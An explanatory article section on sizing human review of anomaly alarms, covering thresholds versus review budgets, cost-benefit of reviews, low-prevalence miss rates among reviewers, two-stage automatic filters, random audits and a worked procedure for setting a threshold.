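A sensible combination is to raise alarms at a fixed cut-off, review the highest-scoring ones first and stop at 200. On most days the team reviews every alarm. During an attack it reviews only the 200 highest-scoring sessions, but it can see from the total of 670 alarms that something is wrong.

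How much a bigger budget helps depends on where the missed anomalies rank. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested fraud detectors on synthetic payments by AI agents. The same detectors caught 26% of attacks with a review budget of 1% of clean sessions, 44% with a budget of either 5% or 10%, and 69% with a budget of 20%. Because of tied scores, the detectors flagged only 6.5% to 7.6% of clean sessions in three runs with a 10% budget.

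The case with the highest score isn't always the best one to review first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks cases by review value, which is the estimated risk of an error multiplied by how fixable and how serious it is, divided by the cost of review. The paper tests this on an artificial set of 720 chatbot answers, half of them wrong, with a budget of 144 reviews. Nearly all the reviews went to wrong answers under both this ranking and a ranking by risk alone, but ranking by value found about 102 errors that the available evidence could correct, compared with about 43 for ranking by risk. Ranking by value also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because many of them were hard to fix.

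A fraud team could similarly put a large payment that it can still stop ahead of a stranger-looking one that has already gone through. Reordering alarms this way doesn't affect the FPR. But if the team uses the combined value to decide which sessions raise an alarm, it has to calibrate on that value instead of the anomaly score.

### When a review is worth its cost

The budget says how many cases the team can review, but not whether it should review that many. A review is worthwhile if

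p × H > c

where p is the probability that the case is a true anomaly, H is the harm that reviewing a true anomaly averts on average, and c is the cost of a review. The break-even probability is c/H.

Suppose a review costs €15. At a precision of 1%, the team pays for an average of 100 reviews, or €1,500, for each anomaly it finds. That is too much for a €300 fraud but well worth it for a data breach that would cost €50,000. Reviewing an alert for such a breach breaks even if the probability that the alert is real is 0.03% (€15/€50,000).

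Whether to lower the threshold depends on the probability that the last cases added to the list are anomalies, which is lower than the average for the whole list. On the ordinary day in the table, moving from the BH list to the fixed cut-off adds about 172 reviews and 2 anomalies, so only about 1.2% of the extra cases are real. Reviewing them costs about €1,300 per anomaly. Lowering the threshold further, to an FPR of 1 in 1,000, would add 831 reviews for one more anomaly, at a cost of about €12,500. If each anomaly would cause €50,000 of avoidable harm, even that step would prevent more harm than it costs, though the company would have to hire about 21 more reviewers. The company should then increase the budget B instead of treating it as fixed.

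A team that opened only cases with at least a 90% chance of being real would be acting as if catching an anomaly were worth no more than about €17. An FDR target of 10% isn't quite as strict, because it applies to the average across the list and not to each case, but it can still be far too strict when the harms are grave.

Even a perfectly precise detector loses money if reviewing each flagged payment costs more than the payment is worth. In Srivastava and Paul's data, the median payment was $0.007, and they assumed that a human review costs $1, or 143 times as much. At the error rates they measured, running the detectors cost 7.2 times as much as the payments they protected. The detectors would break even at a median payment of about $0.05. For smaller payments, Srivastava and Paul suggest reviewing an agent as a whole once enough evidence has accumulated against it.

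*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives how long a company should wait for further signals before acting on an alarm about a computer break-in. In simulations, a simplified version of this waiting rule did better than both acting after a set number of alarms and a policy based on Bayes' theorem alone.

A team knows neither p nor H exactly. It can estimate p for marginal cases from its own records, as the share of real cases among the lowest-scoring alarms it has reviewed. H is harder to estimate, partly because a review averts harm only if the reviewer recognises the anomaly in time. A review can also have drawbacks beyond the reviewer's pay, for example when it involves reading a private conversation that turns out to be innocent.

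### People miss rare targets

The precision of a list of alarms is the proportion of real anomalies among the cases its reviewers see, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed this by having people look for tools in cluttered images. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In a different task, where participants handled 300 emails each, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when only 1% of the emails were attacks.

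If the same miss rates applied to the running example, they would cancel most of the gain from the longer list. Reviewers would recognise 93% of the 5 anomalies on the BH list, or 4.65 a day on average, and 70% of the 7 on the fixed cut-off list, or 4.9. The 172 extra reviews would then yield only one more recognised anomaly every four days, and each additional anomaly would cost about €10,000 to find instead of €1,300. The longer list would still be worthwhile for a harm of €50,000, but not for one of €5,000. The team might avoid some of these misses by putting the few most extreme alarms, most of which are real, in a separate queue.

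Those rates may not hold for alarm review. People in search experiments usually glance at one image for a few seconds, while an alarm reviewer may spend nine minutes on an alarm and consult other records. But training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in people who had just learned to screen luggage. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports a study that mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

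The rarity of each type of target also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for illegal items in a game. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Reviewers who are good at recognising the usual kind of fraud could therefore still overlook a new one.

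Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may stop searching too soon, or demand more evidence before they report a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

### What helps reviewers, and what doesn't

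Many obvious remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the image they had not looked at. Adding a second reader has had mixed results.

Planting known targets among the real searches did help. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among L-shapes, with a T in 10% of 250 real trials. In one condition, they mixed in 50 extra trials that all had a target, and told participants afterwards where it was. Participants then found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. Further experiments suggested that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly help people find targets of the same kind. Airport security already projects fake weapons into X-ray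 images of luggage, mostly to train screeners and measure their performance. Planted cases can measure a review team's miss rate in the same way, but they won't prepare the team for an anomaly unlike any it has seen.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that seven earlier experiments by Wolfe's group also found that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but false alarms increased too in those experiments.

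A majority vote can miss more targets than a single reviewer. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. If each person is more likely than not to miss a target, adding voters makes a miss more likely.

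The same researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling service, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell. The service mixes in images with known answers and gives users feedback on those. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, users missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. The researchers also tried asking for probabilities instead of yes or no, averaging nine people's answers, and correcting the average with a curve fitted to the images with known answers. When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, this reduced misses from 28% for ordinary majority votes to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. A review team could do something similar if its reviewers recorded how likely they thought each case was to be real, and if it had enough cases with known answers.

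For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, where analysts check alarms about possible break-ins. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often produce false positives and 2 disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming, and 4 did not. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate.

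Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these alarms were what one interviewee called benign triggers, meaning that the tool correctly detects the pattern it was designed to detect, but the pattern has a legitimate cause. At one furniture seller, every sale of a "drop table" set off an alarm because the same words form a command that attackers use to delete databases. Giving the tool or the analyst information about what the company sells would fix this better than a stricter threshold.

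The study recruited participants through the researchers' contacts and did not measure how many attacks analysts missed. This is hard to measure because real attacks are rare. Over four years, Yang and colleagues collected 115 million alerts from one centre and knew of only 11 successful attacks.

More time per case doesn't guarantee better judgement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence specific to the problem.

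### Automatic filters before the reviewers

A second detector can check the first one's alarms and pass on only those that still look suspicious. This second stage can be slow and expensive, since it sees few samples. The FPR of the two stages together is

F = F₁ × F₂

where F₁ is the first stage's FPR and F₂ is the share of its false alarms that the second stage passes on. It is tempting to measure F₂ on ordinary benign samples, but that is correct only if the two stages err independently. Suppose each stage flags 1% of ordinary benign sessions. Independent errors would give a combined FPR of 1 in 10,000. But a benign session that looks strange to the first stage will often look strange to the second as well. If the second stage passes on 30% of the first stage's false alarms, the combined FPR is 30 in 10,000, and the team gets about 3,000 false alarms a day instead of 100.

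Du and colleagues tested the second stage on 433 alarms from Tencent's bug scanner, of which 328 were false. The best filters combined an LLM with conventional program analysis and removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, but they kept only 75% to 88% of the real bugs. The version that kept 88% would leave about 20 false alarms and 92 real bugs, which raises precision from 24% to roughly 83% but loses 13 bugs. With the LLM methods they tested, each check took between 2 seconds and 2 minutes and cost at most $0.12. The test excluded alarms with missing context. They say more than 90% of alarms would be false if those were included, so live results could be worse.

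If a filter did equally well in the running example, the team could set its first threshold at an FPR of 1 in 1,000. This would raise 1,000 false alarms and 8 true ones, and the filter would pass about 60 of the false alarms and 7 of the true ones to the reviewers. The team would find as many true anomalies as with the fixed cut-off but would review little more than a third as many alarms. Precision would rise from 4% to about 10%, which might also help reviewers recognise the real cases.

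To get a guarantee for the combined system, the team should calibrate the final alarm and not each stage separately. It runs the first stage on the benign calibration sessions, gives the lowest possible score to every session that this stage does not flag, and scores the rest with the second stage. It then computes conformal p-values from these scores. With 99,999 calibration sessions and a first-stage FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 100 sessions need the resource-intensive second check.

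If the filter outputs only yes or no, the team can't adjust the final threshold, but it can still bound the FPR. For example, if 3 of the 99,999 sessions pass both stages, the FPR is at most about 8 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. The bound is valid only if nobody used those sessions to design the filter.

When detectors run side by side and an alarm from any one of them goes to a reviewer, the combined false-alarm rate is higher than that of each detector alone. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of clean sessions, together flagged 47% of them. They therefore set a single threshold on the combined score.

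### Why some reviews should go to random samples

A team that reviews only alarms learns nothing about the anomalies below its threshold. If the detector misses every case of a common kind of misuse, the alarm list will look the same as if that misuse didn't exist. Reviewing some sessions at random as well can reveal what the detector misses. If 1% of all sessions are anomalous and the team reviews 20 random sessions a day for 30 days, it has a 99.8% chance of drawing at least one anomalous session.

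Random reviews can't confirm that anomalies are very rare, however. When none of n independent samples is anomalous, the 95% upper limit on prevalence is about 3/n (the rule of three). If all 600 sessions are clean, the limit is therefore about 0.5%, or 5,000 anomalies a day, which is 500 times the true number in the running example. To bring the limit down to 10 a day, the team would need 300,000 clean reviews, which would take 41 years at 20 a day. The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every anomaly they open. If they miss 30%, the limit from 600 clean reviews rises to about 0.7%.

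Sampling just below the threshold gives more information about near misses. Suppose the team reviews 20 random sessions a day from the 800 ranked 201st to 1,000th. If it finds no anomalies in a month, the same rule limits anomalies in this band to 0.5% of 800, or 4 a day. If it finds one, that suggests about 40 in the band over the month, because the team reviews only one session in 40. The team should divide its audits between the band and the rest of the traffic, since an anomaly that the detector can't distinguish from normal traffic could rank anywhere.

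### From a budget to a threshold

For the running example, with 99,999 benign calibration sessions, the whole calculation could go as follows:

1. **Count the reviews.** Thirty reviewer hours a day at nine minutes per case give B = 200.
2. **Set some aside.** The team keeps 20 reviews for random samples and 10 for planted cases, which leaves 170 for alarms.
3. **Allow for daily variation.** To stay within 170 alarms on 95% of days, it aims for an average of at most 150.
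4. **Leave room for true alarms.** Allowing for 10 a day leaves 140 false alarms among a million sessions, so the limit on the FPR is 1.4 in 10,000.
5. **Allow for calibration error.** The single-threshold certificate described earlier, at 95% confidence, puts the threshold at the 8th-highest calibration score. The team can then expect about 80 false alarms a day. With 999,999 calibration sessions it could use the 121st-highest score and expect about 121.
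6. **Use the spare capacity.** The team opens alarms from the highest score down. If it has time left at the end of the day, it continues with the highest-scoring sessions that raised no alarm.
7. **Check the results each month.** The team compares the number of alarms with the number it expected, and counts how many planted cases its reviewers caught. It also calculates the share of real cases among the lowest-scoring ones it opened. If that share is well above c/H, there is a case for hiring more reviewers. If it is well below, the team should raise the threshold and spend more time on each remaining case.
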